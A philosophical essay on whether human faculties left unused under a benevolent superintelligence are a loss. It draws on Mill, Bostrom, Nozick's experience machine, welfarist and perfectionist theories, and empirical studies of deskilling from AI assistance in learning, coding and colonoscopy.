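# Whether unused human faculties are a loss once a superintelligence makes them unnecessary

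## What would it mean for human faculties to become unnecessary?

People develop powers such as reasoning, imagination and skilled action largely by having to use them. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued over whether these powers matter only for their results or also in themselves. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than any human at every kind of thinking, would isolate this question unusually well. If it did everything for people, kindly and well, would they lose anything by not using their own powers?

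In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill examined a political version of the case. A common saying in Britain was that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill thought this badly wrong. To argue against it without relying on the usual complaint that despots turn out cruel, he assumed a despot under whom good laws replace bad ones, the best people hold every office, justice is sound, and taxes are as light as circumstances allow.

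Mill points out how much he is conceding. To govern like that, a monarch would have to be "all-seeing", with correct and detailed information about every branch of administration in every district, and he would have only the same twenty-four hours a day as the humblest labourer. Failing that, he would have to pick out from his subjects a large number of honest and able officials, along with the very few he could trust to supervise the others. Mill doubts that a person fit for the job would take it, except to escape something intolerable.

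A superintelligence would remove these doubts, since it could monitor every clinic and water main at once without tiring, and could run more copies of itself instead of recruiting ministers. Mill also worries about succession. He says that two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to resist his harsher successor, Tiberius. A machine need not die and be replaced by something worse, so this danger disappears if the machine stays benevolent. We can assume that in a thought experiment, but it is a very large assumption about any real system. Competence would still not answer Mill's complaint about the subjects' standing. Even if a despot let them run most of their own affairs, they would hold that freedom "on sufferance", since he could take it back at any moment.

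Mill's main objection to despotism is that a despot would stunt his subjects however well he governed. Even if the practical difficulties were overcome, he writes, one man of "superhuman mental activity" would manage the affairs of a "mentally passive people" and decide everything that concerns them collectively. Their intellects would suffer because, he claims, few people think hard when nothing practical will come of it. Their feelings would suffer too, because a person with nothing to do for his country will not care for it, and even affection within a family depends on people doing things for one another. Mill adds that the despot could not easily solve this through education, because people who had really learned to think would want to govern themselves.

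Better government makes this objection stronger. Mill calls a good despotism more harmful than a bad one, at least in an advanced country, because it relaxes people more thoroughly.

A superintelligence differs from Mill's despot in two ways. First, the despot manages only collective affairs, so families still have to conduct what Mill calls "the common business of life", which keeps some practical intelligence going within a narrow range. A superintelligence could take over that business too, including shopping and family quarrels. Second, the despot makes disobedience a crime, but a superintelligence would not have to forbid anything. People might gradually become passive simply because its choices always turned out better than their own.

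### Faculties, and two ways they can matter

A faculty is a general human power that grows with use, and it is broader than a skill. Reading a tide table is a skill, while deciding whether to sail in doubtful weather takes judgment, which the same person also needs to choose a career or settle a dispute. Someone can therefore hand a skill to a machine and keep the faculty behind it, as a shopkeeper who uses a calculator may still reason well about money. Development is the growth of a faculty from a child's potential into a working power, and exercise is the use of that power. A sleeping chess master has a highly developed faculty but is not exercising it.

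Practical reason, the power to form aims, weigh them and decide how to act on them, is the faculty most directly at stake under a benevolent ruler. It differs from agency, which means directing one's own life and affecting the world through one's own decisions. Prisoners may think very clearly about what to do and still have very little agency, because they can act on so few of their decisions.

Whether a faculty would still matter once a machine did its work depends on what kind of value it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value that a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Instrumental value comes from a thing's effects. A harbour pilot's judgment has instrumental value because it keeps ships off the sandbanks, and it loses that value when a machine steers better. The judgment may still have some instrumental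 value if the pilot enjoys using it, since pleasure is also an effect. But suppose the pilot would enjoy an afternoon of music just as much. Anyone who still thinks it a pity that the judgment goes unused must think it has intrinsic value.

Mill argues that passive nations decline and that stronger or less civilised neighbours conquer them. Since passivity therefore harms people's minds and their fortunes together, he had no need to say which harm was his real objection. That distinction becomes necessary only with a superintelligence that could protect its people from both decline and conquest.

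### Shallow and deep redundancy

Mill's subjects have become redundant only in politics. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) extends the idea to a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book explains that Bostrom distinguishes this deep redundancy from shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken over only paid work.

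Most people today must earn money to pay the rent. Under shallow redundancy, they can pay it without a job, but anyone who wants to be fit still has to go running. Under deep redundancy, running is also unnecessary because microscopic robots condition the body during sleep. In Bostrom's account, studying becomes unnecessary too, once a machine can write new knowledge and skills directly into the brain.

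Shallow redundancy leaves people with plenty to do for themselves and for one another, and Bostrom regards the resulting loss of purpose as a fairly superficial problem. Deep redundancy also removes the things people have to do, from earning the rent to brushing their teeth. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares these tasks to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He asks whether people without them would become "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give their lives structure. In some activities, human effort might even do harm. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Bostrom imagines machines so good at raising children that a parent who insisted on doing the job would be "slightly harming" the child. He allows a few exceptions, such as a child's drawing for its parents, which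 matters because of who made it.

Neither kind of redundancy exists yet, but AI already does some of the most demanding intellectual work. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). AI is weaker at judgment. In tests by the evaluation nonprofit METR that month, models still fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

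### Four residents of one town

"Unused" covers several conditions, and a person might mind one but not another. A person may never develop a faculty, may develop it and let it decay, may keep it without using it, or may use it even though nothing depends on the result.

Imagine a small harbour town in a state of deep redundancy. A superintelligence runs the port, the clinics and the council, and also handles smaller matters, such as what people eat and whom they might like to meet. Four residents, Nell, Arthur, Farida and Joan, are healthy, safe and equally content. They have good friends and get what they want. They differ in the state of their practical reason.

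Nell is twenty-five and never developed her faculties. She had an ordinary child's potential, but from her earliest years the superintelligence met each of her wants before she had to weigh it against another. She has tastes and moods but has never had a plan.

Arthur, who is seventy, ran the harbour for fifteen years and brought up two children on his own. When the machine arrived, he let it make the hard decisions, then the easy ones. He isn't ill, but his judgment has decayed so far from disuse that he can't reason through a choice between two holidays, so the machine picks one and he enjoys it.

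Farida was the town's magistrate. Her judgment is as good as it was on her last day in court, and she could overrule the machine on anything to do with her own life, but she never bothers to. Today, someone like Farida might end up like Arthur. But a technology that keeps muscles in condition during sleep might have a counterpart for judgment. Farida's town has one, so she can stay as she is for life.

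Joan uses her practical reason every day. She makes her own plans, works out what she owes her sister, and belongs to an amateur council that argues about the harbour budget. The machine has already settled the budget, and it would catch any mistake of Joan's before it harmed anyone. If she gave up deciding tomorrow, her life and the town would run just as smoothly. She directs her own life, which is one half of agency, but she has very little of the other half, because her decisions change almost nothing beyond that life.

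| Resident | Developed practical reason? | Still has it? | Uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nell | No | No | No |
| Arthur | Yes | No | No |
| Farida | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row changes one answer from the row above, so a preference between adjacent rows shows what a person values. Anyone who thinks Joan's life is better than Farida's must value exercising the faculty, because Farida has everything else. Anyone who ranks Farida level with Joan but above Arthur cares about having the power but not about using it. Arthur and Nell differ only in their pasts, and it is hard to say who is better off, because Arthur had his years at the harbour but is also the only one of the four who has lost a power he once had. Nobody in the town is needed now as Arthur was at forty, when a bad decision of his could put a ship aground. If his life then was better than Joan's is now,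 the reason must be that he was needed, since both lives involve exercising the faculty.

The equal contentment is artificial, since real people in these four positions would probably not be equally happy, and nobody can say in advance who would be happiest. But if Joan were also the happiest, people with different ideas of what makes a life good could all agree that hers was the best and never find out that they disagreed.

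### Welfarism and perfectionism

The two main ideas of this kind are welfarism and perfectionism. Welfarism is the view that only well-being is good in itself. Bramble's *Welfarism* says that how good a possible world is compared with others depends entirely on how individuals fare in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as whatever is ultimately good for a person and sets out several theories of what that is. Hedonists think it is the balance of pleasure over pain, and desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. In arguments about idle faculties, welfarists usually hold one of these two theories, and "welfarism" without further qualification means welfarism combined with either of them. A welfarist of this sort would rank Nell, Arthur, Farida and Joan equally, because they are equal in pleasure and in satisfied desire.

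Perfectionism is the view that developing and exercising characteristic human powers is good in itself. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that the word does not refer here to fussing over details. Some perfectionists ground the good in human nature, and others simply list objective goods such as knowledge and difficult achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), they agree that these things are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. A perfectionist who counts practical reason among the characteristic powers will think that Joan has something good that Nell lacks, however cheerful Nell may be.

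A person can consistently be both a welfarist and a perfectionist. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* describes a perfectionism about well-being, the view that people's lives go well when, and because, they realise their capacities. Someone who holds this view can also believe that only well-being is good in itself. They will say that Nell is worse off than Joan because Nell is missing part of what well-being consists in.

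Other perfectionists are concerned with excellence, which may require sacrificing one's own well-being. They can therefore call Nell's life less excellent than Joan's without claiming that it is worse for Nell. Bramble quotes an objection from the philosopher Simon Keller, who thinks there seems to be something fetishistic about making people worse off to uphold a value that is, in the case at hand, "of no good to anyone". Disturbing Nell's contentment so that the town might contain more excellence looks like an example. The perfectionist about well-being can reply that the disturbance would be for Nell's own good, but then has to explain how something she neither wants nor enjoys can be good for her. Hedonists and desire theorists think that no such explanation will work. They disagree with both kinds of perfectionist about whether using a faculty matters apart from pleasure and desire.

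## Do abilities decline when AI does the work?

In the harbour town, Nell never developed her judgment because a machine met her wants, and Arthur lost his by leaving decisions to it. Both stories depend on a factual claim, which Mill also accepted, that people keep their abilities only while they have to use them. If that is false, people would stay as capable as ever even if a superintelligence did everything. Researchers can already partly test this, because many people now give AI work they used to do themselves.

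Someone who does worse without AI after a period of using it may do so for several reasons. A pupil may never have learned to solve equations because a chatbot solved them. A doctor may have lost a skill that took years to build. Someone else may have let one skill decline in order to work on another, which may be worthwhile. Or the person may still have the skill but not be trying as hard. A single low score isn't enough to determine which of these happened. High scores with AI aren't enough either, because they measure the person and the machine together.

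### Learning with AI at hand

The evidence of harm is strongest for people who are still learning. In a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), about a thousand high-school pupils practised mathematics. Pupils with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse in a later exam that they sat alone. A third group used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. These pupils did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable deficit. This is probably because the hints left them to do the thinking, but the trial randomised only the type of tutor and could not establish how much of the work pupils did themselves.

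Experienced adults can miss out on learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library none of them had used before. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The two groups differed most on finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

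How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who first generated the code and then questioned the assistant about it averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, and the participants chose their own methods, so the more motivated people may have chosen the better methods. The experiment took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that carry out a task with little prompting, because writing a question to an assistant at least makes a programmer think about the problem.

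In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied the willingness to keep trying, which is broader than a skill. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The second fractions experiment is more reliable than the first, which excluded weak participants in a way that may have exaggerated the gap between people who had used AI and those who hadn't. In the second, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for eleven problems, then lost it without warning for three more. That group solved 71% of the last three problems, while the group that had worked alone throughout solved 77%. In the reading experiment the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group skipped 8% of the questions while the other group skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment, skipping was significantly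 more common only among people who had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those who had asked it for hints did about as well as the people without AI.

Fifteen minutes of AI help can hardly have made anyone forget how fractions work. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. The group without AI had also just practised on eleven problems, which may account for part of the gap. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, so the effect may have worn off by then. Their pay did not depend on right answers, and they might have tried harder if it had. The idea that unused abilities decay therefore explains the results no better than Mill's view that people need a practical reason to think hard.

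Other experiments have found a benefit or no harm. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, also in Fan's review, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains without it. In another trial, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. But when Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points below those who had studied in the traditional way.

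Fan seems right to conclude that nothing yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials are small and tied to particular settings, and the huge records of how people use AI do not include what those people can do alone. But together, the trials make it hard to believe either that AI always stunts learners or that it never does. The people who do worst are usually those who let AI produce the answer.

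### Losing a skill already acquired

Arthur's case is different, since he once had good judgment. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had almost 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

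The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves think relying on AI may have made the doctors less motivated and focused when it was off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the finding as a signal, meaning it suggests a hypothesis for better studies to test.

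One such study has since found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, and the remaining rise largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The less experienced doctors therefore did better while using AI, but it had little lasting effect on their performance without it.

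The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors lost some vigilance but kept their skill. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase (one did only fourteen), and novices' improvement over time might have hidden a decline. Doctors in both countries also kept performing colonoscopies themselves, with or without AI, so neither study can show what happens to people who give up a skill completely, as Arthur did.

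### From narrow skills to practical reason

People who lose one skill may be building another. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI spent less time writing code and more time framing questions and making sense of the answers. They may have improved at these skills, but the quiz did not test them.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI has made a task unnecessary, just as calculators made it unnecessary to look up logarithms in tables. The second is that a skill has become less worth teaching. The third claim is much stronger: people no longer need the practice that used to help them develop some wider capacity. A pupil may never need to write an essay for its own sake, but writing essays may be how she learns what counts as evidence and when to distrust a conclusion. Losing enough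 narrow skills might therefore eventually damage practical reason.

None of the experiments shows that practical reason declines when AI does the work. The programmers who failed to learn a new library still had to plan their careers and settle arguments at home, which call on practical reason far more than learning a library does. Deciding what to hand over to AI also requires it. Surveys have linked frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. For open-ended diagnosis, Sánchez found only one randomised trial, in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The trial did not test whether doctors reasoned worse after using the model. Liu and colleagues' result on giving up comes closest to showing a decline, because someone who gives up easily will carry out few plans. But it covers only the few minutes after the AI was removed.

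A proper study would have to follow people for years as AI took over more of their ordinary decisions, and compare them with a similar group who kept deciding for themselves. Fan says any study of lasting ability needs a test without AI at the start, another after a delay, and problems the participants have not practised. The researchers would also have to record who did the thinking, because some people read hints passively and others check every answer a machine gives them.

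For practical reason, the new problems might include whether to move to another town to look after a sick parent. That question has no agreed answer, but researchers could still judge whether people notice the main options, can explain what matters most to them, revise the plan when the facts change, and carry it out. They would have to raise the stakes for some participants to distinguish those who can't decide well from those who don't bother to. They would also have to find out what people did with the effort they saved, since someone who stops planning meals may put that effort into planning a novel. Nobody could ethically assign children at random to a life like Nell's, so evidence about the extreme case will probably remain indirect, coming from sources such as studies of people who stop working.

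### Enfeeblement and care

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of "human enfeeblement", in which people gradually lose the knowledge and know-how needed to keep civilisation going as machines take over more work. They become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase that Rousse (2026) quotes in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Russell thinks that technical fixes won't be enough and that the culture must come to value autonomy, agency and ability.

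Much of this danger is practical. Passengers who can't sail are in trouble if the crew fails or turns on them. If the crew is perfectly reliable, as the thought experiment assumes, losing the ability to sail harms the passengers only if the ability was worth having for some other reason.

Rousse argues, against Russell, that what is most at risk is the capacity to care, meaning the capacity for people and projects to matter to someone at all. Rousse breaks this capacity down into skills that grow with practice. People must be open to concerns they did not plan for and able to put a vague unease into words. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women see a pattern in how others treated them at work and organise against it. People must also commit themselves without guarantees, and coordinate with others by making requests and keeping promises. An AI that drafts everyone's positions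 and always picks the best option would remove the occasions for practising these skills. Eventually people might become passive and uninterested, and little would matter to them.

That describes Nell quite well, and Mill made a similar claim about affection within families. But Rousse makes a philosophical argument and does not measure any decline in care, and caring may be hardier than the argument implies. A father whose baby a machine feeds and changes may love the baby just as much. We don't know whether he would still love the child in the same way after years of having nothing to do for it, and the experiments on fractions and colonoscopy don't address that question.

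Yao is more concerned with institutions. Yao argues that even when AI does the visible work, people need to be able to set aims, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or revise an arrangement, and take part in shared practices. Yao calls the learning that preserves these capacities "post-instrumental", and their erosion "capacity dissolution". Unlike ordinary deskilling, capacity dissolution can happen while specialists keep all their skills. For example, a public agency may issue correct decisions faster than ever, even though applicants can't reach anyone able to explain them.

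The argument depends on the assumption that AI has no rightful authority to choose the aims, even if it could carry out every task perfectly. People would then still have something to learn, because they would have to choose the aims themselves. In the harbour town, the superintelligence chooses the aims too, and the residents are happy to let it. Anyone who objects to that arrangement would need to explain why people should set their own aims even when a machine would set better ones.

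### Practising moral judgment with a machine

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that technology may cause people to lose moral skills, which she calls moral deskilling. People learn to judge what a situation demands by facing such situations repeatedly, so they may lose that skill if a technology removes the situations. A robot that nurses an elderly mother, for instance, spares her son the work through which he might have learned patience.

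Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, consider the same danger in AI advisers. They think a man with no interest in finance can reasonably leave his retirement savings to an adviser, human or artificial, and accept that he will never be good at investing. Moral choices seem different to them. Someone who always defers to a machine on serious moral questions, and can only repeat its reasons, has arguably failed to develop an important part of himself. This is a judgment about what a person ought to become rather than a prediction about skills, so a welfarist could reject it while accepting every fact about deskilling.

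They also reply that an adviser can help users without giving verdicts. Lara and Deckers, for example, have proposed a Socratic adviser that would question users until they worked out a sounder view for themselves. Even when an adviser recommends an answer, users can examine its reasons and overrule it.

There is some evidence that practice of this sort works. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, also covered in Fan's review, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, without the AI doing the task for them. Kind people need to be able to find the right words, though doing so in an exercise is not the same as being kind.

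Getting people to choose the practice is harder. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants could ask the assistant for hints, but 61% of those with access to it said they had used it mainly to get answers. A superintelligence could ask Nell Socratic questions every morning, but she could always ask it to just tell her what to do.

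## If people are happy and get what they want, is anything lost?

Suppose Nell asks the machine what to do every morning for the rest of her life, does what it tells her, and her days go well. She is never bored or ashamed, and her friends like her as she is. Anyone who thinks she has lost something has to explain who is worse off, since no one, including Nell, has a complaint. Welfarists find it strange to say that something harms Nell if she never feels it and wouldn't mind if she knew about it.

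Most decisions that exercise practical reason today are ordinary ones, such as which bill can wait another month or whether one can afford a day off to see a doctor about a lump. A machine that took over these decisions would deprive people of some practice in reasoning, but it would also spare them a great deal of fear. Welfarists think the fear is plainly bad, and they ask what is good about the practice apart from its results.

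Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* offers a more general argument, based on an "experience requirement" that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. Arguing over a harbour budget feels different from lying in the sun, so this requirement alone does not show that the four residents are equally well off. Hedonists conclude that they are by adding that only the pleasantness of an experience counts. On this view, Arthur's decline would have harmed him if it had distressed him, but he is as content as the others.

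Arthur is a harder case for desire theorists. At forty he may have wanted very much not to become a man who can't choose his own holiday. If past desires count, his life, unlike Nell's, has gone against his wishes, and that counts against it despite his good years at the harbour. Some desire theorists avoid this result by counting a desire only while the person still has it. Arthur gave this one up long ago, so they rank him level with the other three, as hedonists do.

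Another version of the theory counts only informed desires, meaning those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. It explains why a thirsty man gains nothing from getting the drink he wants if he doesn't know it is poisoned. Joan's desire to run her own life would probably survive this test. So would Farida's indifference, because she knows from her years as a magistrate what deciding is like and doesn't miss it. But Nell can't fully know what she is missing without developing the faculty she lacks. An informed Nell might want Joan's life, or she might not, but she would be so unlike the real Nell that it is unclear why her wishes should determine what is good for the real one. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood complains that his colleagues use ideal desires to answer whatever objection comes up, and points out that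 even a fully informed person could change their mind about what they want for its own sake.

### Practical reasons to keep people capable

Welfarists still have good reasons to want people to use their faculties. If the machine failed, or treated people worse than everyone had expected, those who could still run a port would suffer much less. This is the practical side of Russell's worry about enfeeblement. Many people also enjoy doing difficult things well.

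A third reason comes from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, whose self-determination theory holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, closeness to others, and competence, which means feeling able to deal effectively with their surroundings. *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures* (Chen et al., 2015) surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those whose need for competence was better met reported greater well-being, even after the researchers accounted for the other two needs. This link did not detectably depend on how much people wanted their needs met. Nell might therefore feel flat without competence even though she has never wanted it.

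A survey like this can't determine whether competence makes people happy or happy people feel competent. In *On the Causal Effects of Perceived Competence on Intrinsic Motivation*, Vallerand and Reid (1984) praised some students for their performance on a balancing task and criticised others. Praise made students feel more competent and more interested in the task for its own sake, while criticism had the opposite effect. This experiment is better evidence of causation, but it measured interest in a task rather than happiness in general.

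Now suppose the superintelligence provides all these goods in other ways. It has an independent backup, and a few hundred volunteers keep up the old skills in case both systems fail. Even without the backup, insurance would require only enough capable people, even if they didn't use their abilities every day. The need for insurance is a reason to prefer Farida's condition to Arthur's, but not Joan's to Farida's, because Farida's judgment would be just as good in an emergency. Enjoyment is even easier to replace, since Joan, like the harbour pilot, might enjoy an afternoon of music just as much.

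Competence is a harder case, because researchers usually measure it by asking people how capable they feel. If the feeling is all that people need, the machine could supply it through praise and easy successes. Even if people need real challenges, those challenges may not have to matter to anyone else. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*, Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006) found that players who felt more competent in a game enjoyed it more and tended to feel better afterwards. If people could not thrive without real responsibility, the machine would have to leave them some, at least until it could change their psychology to remove that need. A welfarist would then have no reason to prefer Joan's life to Nell's.

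Consistent welfarists accept this conclusion. They can add that nobody can justify such assumptions about a real machine, so for now they may give much the same practical advice as perfectionists.

### Two machines

In *The Experience Machine*, the best-known argument against hedonism, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and he suggests three reasons. First, most of us would want to write the novel, not just feel as if we had written it. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Third, we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

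Unlike people in the experience machine, the residents of the harbour town have real friends, the ships really come in, and nobody deceives them about who runs the port. So someone could refuse the machine only because they dislike illusion and still have no objection to the town.

Nozick then describes two more machines, which philosophers discuss much less often. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. A result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced, and would contribute their share to any joint effort. If a woman would have built a school, the machine would produce the school, with real children in it, and the only thing missing would be her building it.

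The result machine fits the question about unused faculties better, because it keeps the real world and removes only the person's own activity. It also produces exactly what the person would have produced, so nobody can defend her efforts by saying they would have led to something better. The superintelligence in the harbour town even improves on what the residents would have done. Farida in effect has the benefits of both extra machines, since she has excellent judgment and gets good results without using it. The result machine could do little for Nell, who has never had a plan for it to carry out.

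Nozick says the most disturbing thing about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us. A hedonist can reply that the builder wanted the school for the children's sake, and that if she also wanted the satisfaction of building it, the machine could give her that too.

### How people answer

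Philosophers long treated the refusal to plug into Nozick's experience machine as decisive. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality when asked Nozick's original question. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71% did with a shorter version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that the story rules out, such as fear that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39% of other people.

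Some of the refusals may also come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Even when they would wake up as a millionaire in Monaco, 50% chose to stay. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have left. The groups were small, with about 24 students each. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this explanation and adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

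The students in the reversed story may have had a better reason for staying, because they would have lost everyone they knew by leaving. The philosopher Basil Smith has argued that wanting to keep one's friends is rational. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) tested how much relationships matter. When he offered 140 Americans a place in a machine, 42% thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that their families and friends had already plugged into separate machines and were out of reach, and 68% of this group thought accepting would be best. Many people who seem to value reality may therefore mainly value being with their family and friends.

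Weijers also tried to remove the biases one at a time. In his final version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is the status quo. About 55% said Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug in themselves in Nozick's version. Of the roughly forty-point difference, about sixteen points came from removing distracting details, twelve from choosing for a stranger, and the last twelve from making neither life the status quo. Status quo bias therefore seems to be real, but it explains less than a third of the change.

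Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one, so people who recommend it may believe that reality matters, but less than so much extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 out of 81 people chose reality for Boris. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 said they would have done so.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious difficulty, known as the freebie problem. If people give up nothing by choosing reality, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters in itself should choose it. Similarly, because Farida and Joan are equally content, people might pick Joan's life just to be safe. To find out how much people value using a faculty, researchers would have to ask how much contentment they would give up for it.

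None of these experiments used the result machine, so they provide only indirect evidence about faculties. The closest comparison is between two versions of Weijers's story about Boris. In the earlier version, people in the machine really made their own decisions, and 60% of respondents said Boris should choose it. In the later version, people in the machine only felt as if they made their own decisions, and 55% said he should. The difference could be chance, and the surveys took place a year apart. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a daily pill that makes almost every experience pleasant, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. People who take the pill can still act in the real world. The result therefore suggests that many people object less to constant pleasure than to giving up the rest of their lives for it, but it doesn't show how many would mind giving up only their own activity.

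Responses were most hostile when Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which a machine gives every sentient being constant pure pleasure, with no simulated life. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should want to achieve. But even Nell has friends and outings, so people could find that world repellent and still think her life a good one.

Status quo bias is still a problem for anyone judging the town. Almost everyone who considers Nell's life has spent their own making decisions, and people brought up as she was might be as reluctant to start making them as others would be to stop.

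### Do we value faculties only because they were useful?

If careful experiments found that people strongly prefer to do things themselves, even when this gives them less pleasure, hedonists could still try to explain the preference away. People who could reason and act well have usually fared better than people who couldn't, so parents and teachers had good reason to praise these abilities. A sailor who loves seamanship for its own sake will practise on calm days, and will cope better in a storm than one who practises only when he sees the need. If a machine then made storms harmless, he would probably still think that seamanship mattered in itself.

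Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, argues that in the actual world, treating things other than pleasure as ends in themselves may be the best way to get pleasure. People would then have intuitions that conflict with hedonism even if hedonism were true, so the intuitions are poor evidence against it. Matthew Silverstein makes the bolder claim that a desire for pleasure lies behind the formation of all our desires. This is harder to believe, because many people knowingly turn down the more pleasant option, and Silverstein has to attribute their choice to a desire they are not aware of.

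Perfectionists might answer that a belief can be both useful and true. People learned arithmetic because it helped them trade and build, which is no reason to doubt it. But arithmetic is useful largely because it is correct, since a merchant who adds wrongly loses money. The comparison fails because loving seamanship for its own sake would help a sailor survive even if seamanship had no value in itself.

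A better reply for perfectionists is that pleasure and pain were also useful to our ancestors, drawing them towards food and away from injury. If usefulness discredits our belief in the value of faculties, it should discredit our belief in the value of pleasure too. Hedonists can say that pleasure is a special case, because anyone who feels it knows directly that it is good. Even if they are right, this shows only that pleasure is good, which perfectionists can accept, and not that nothing else is.

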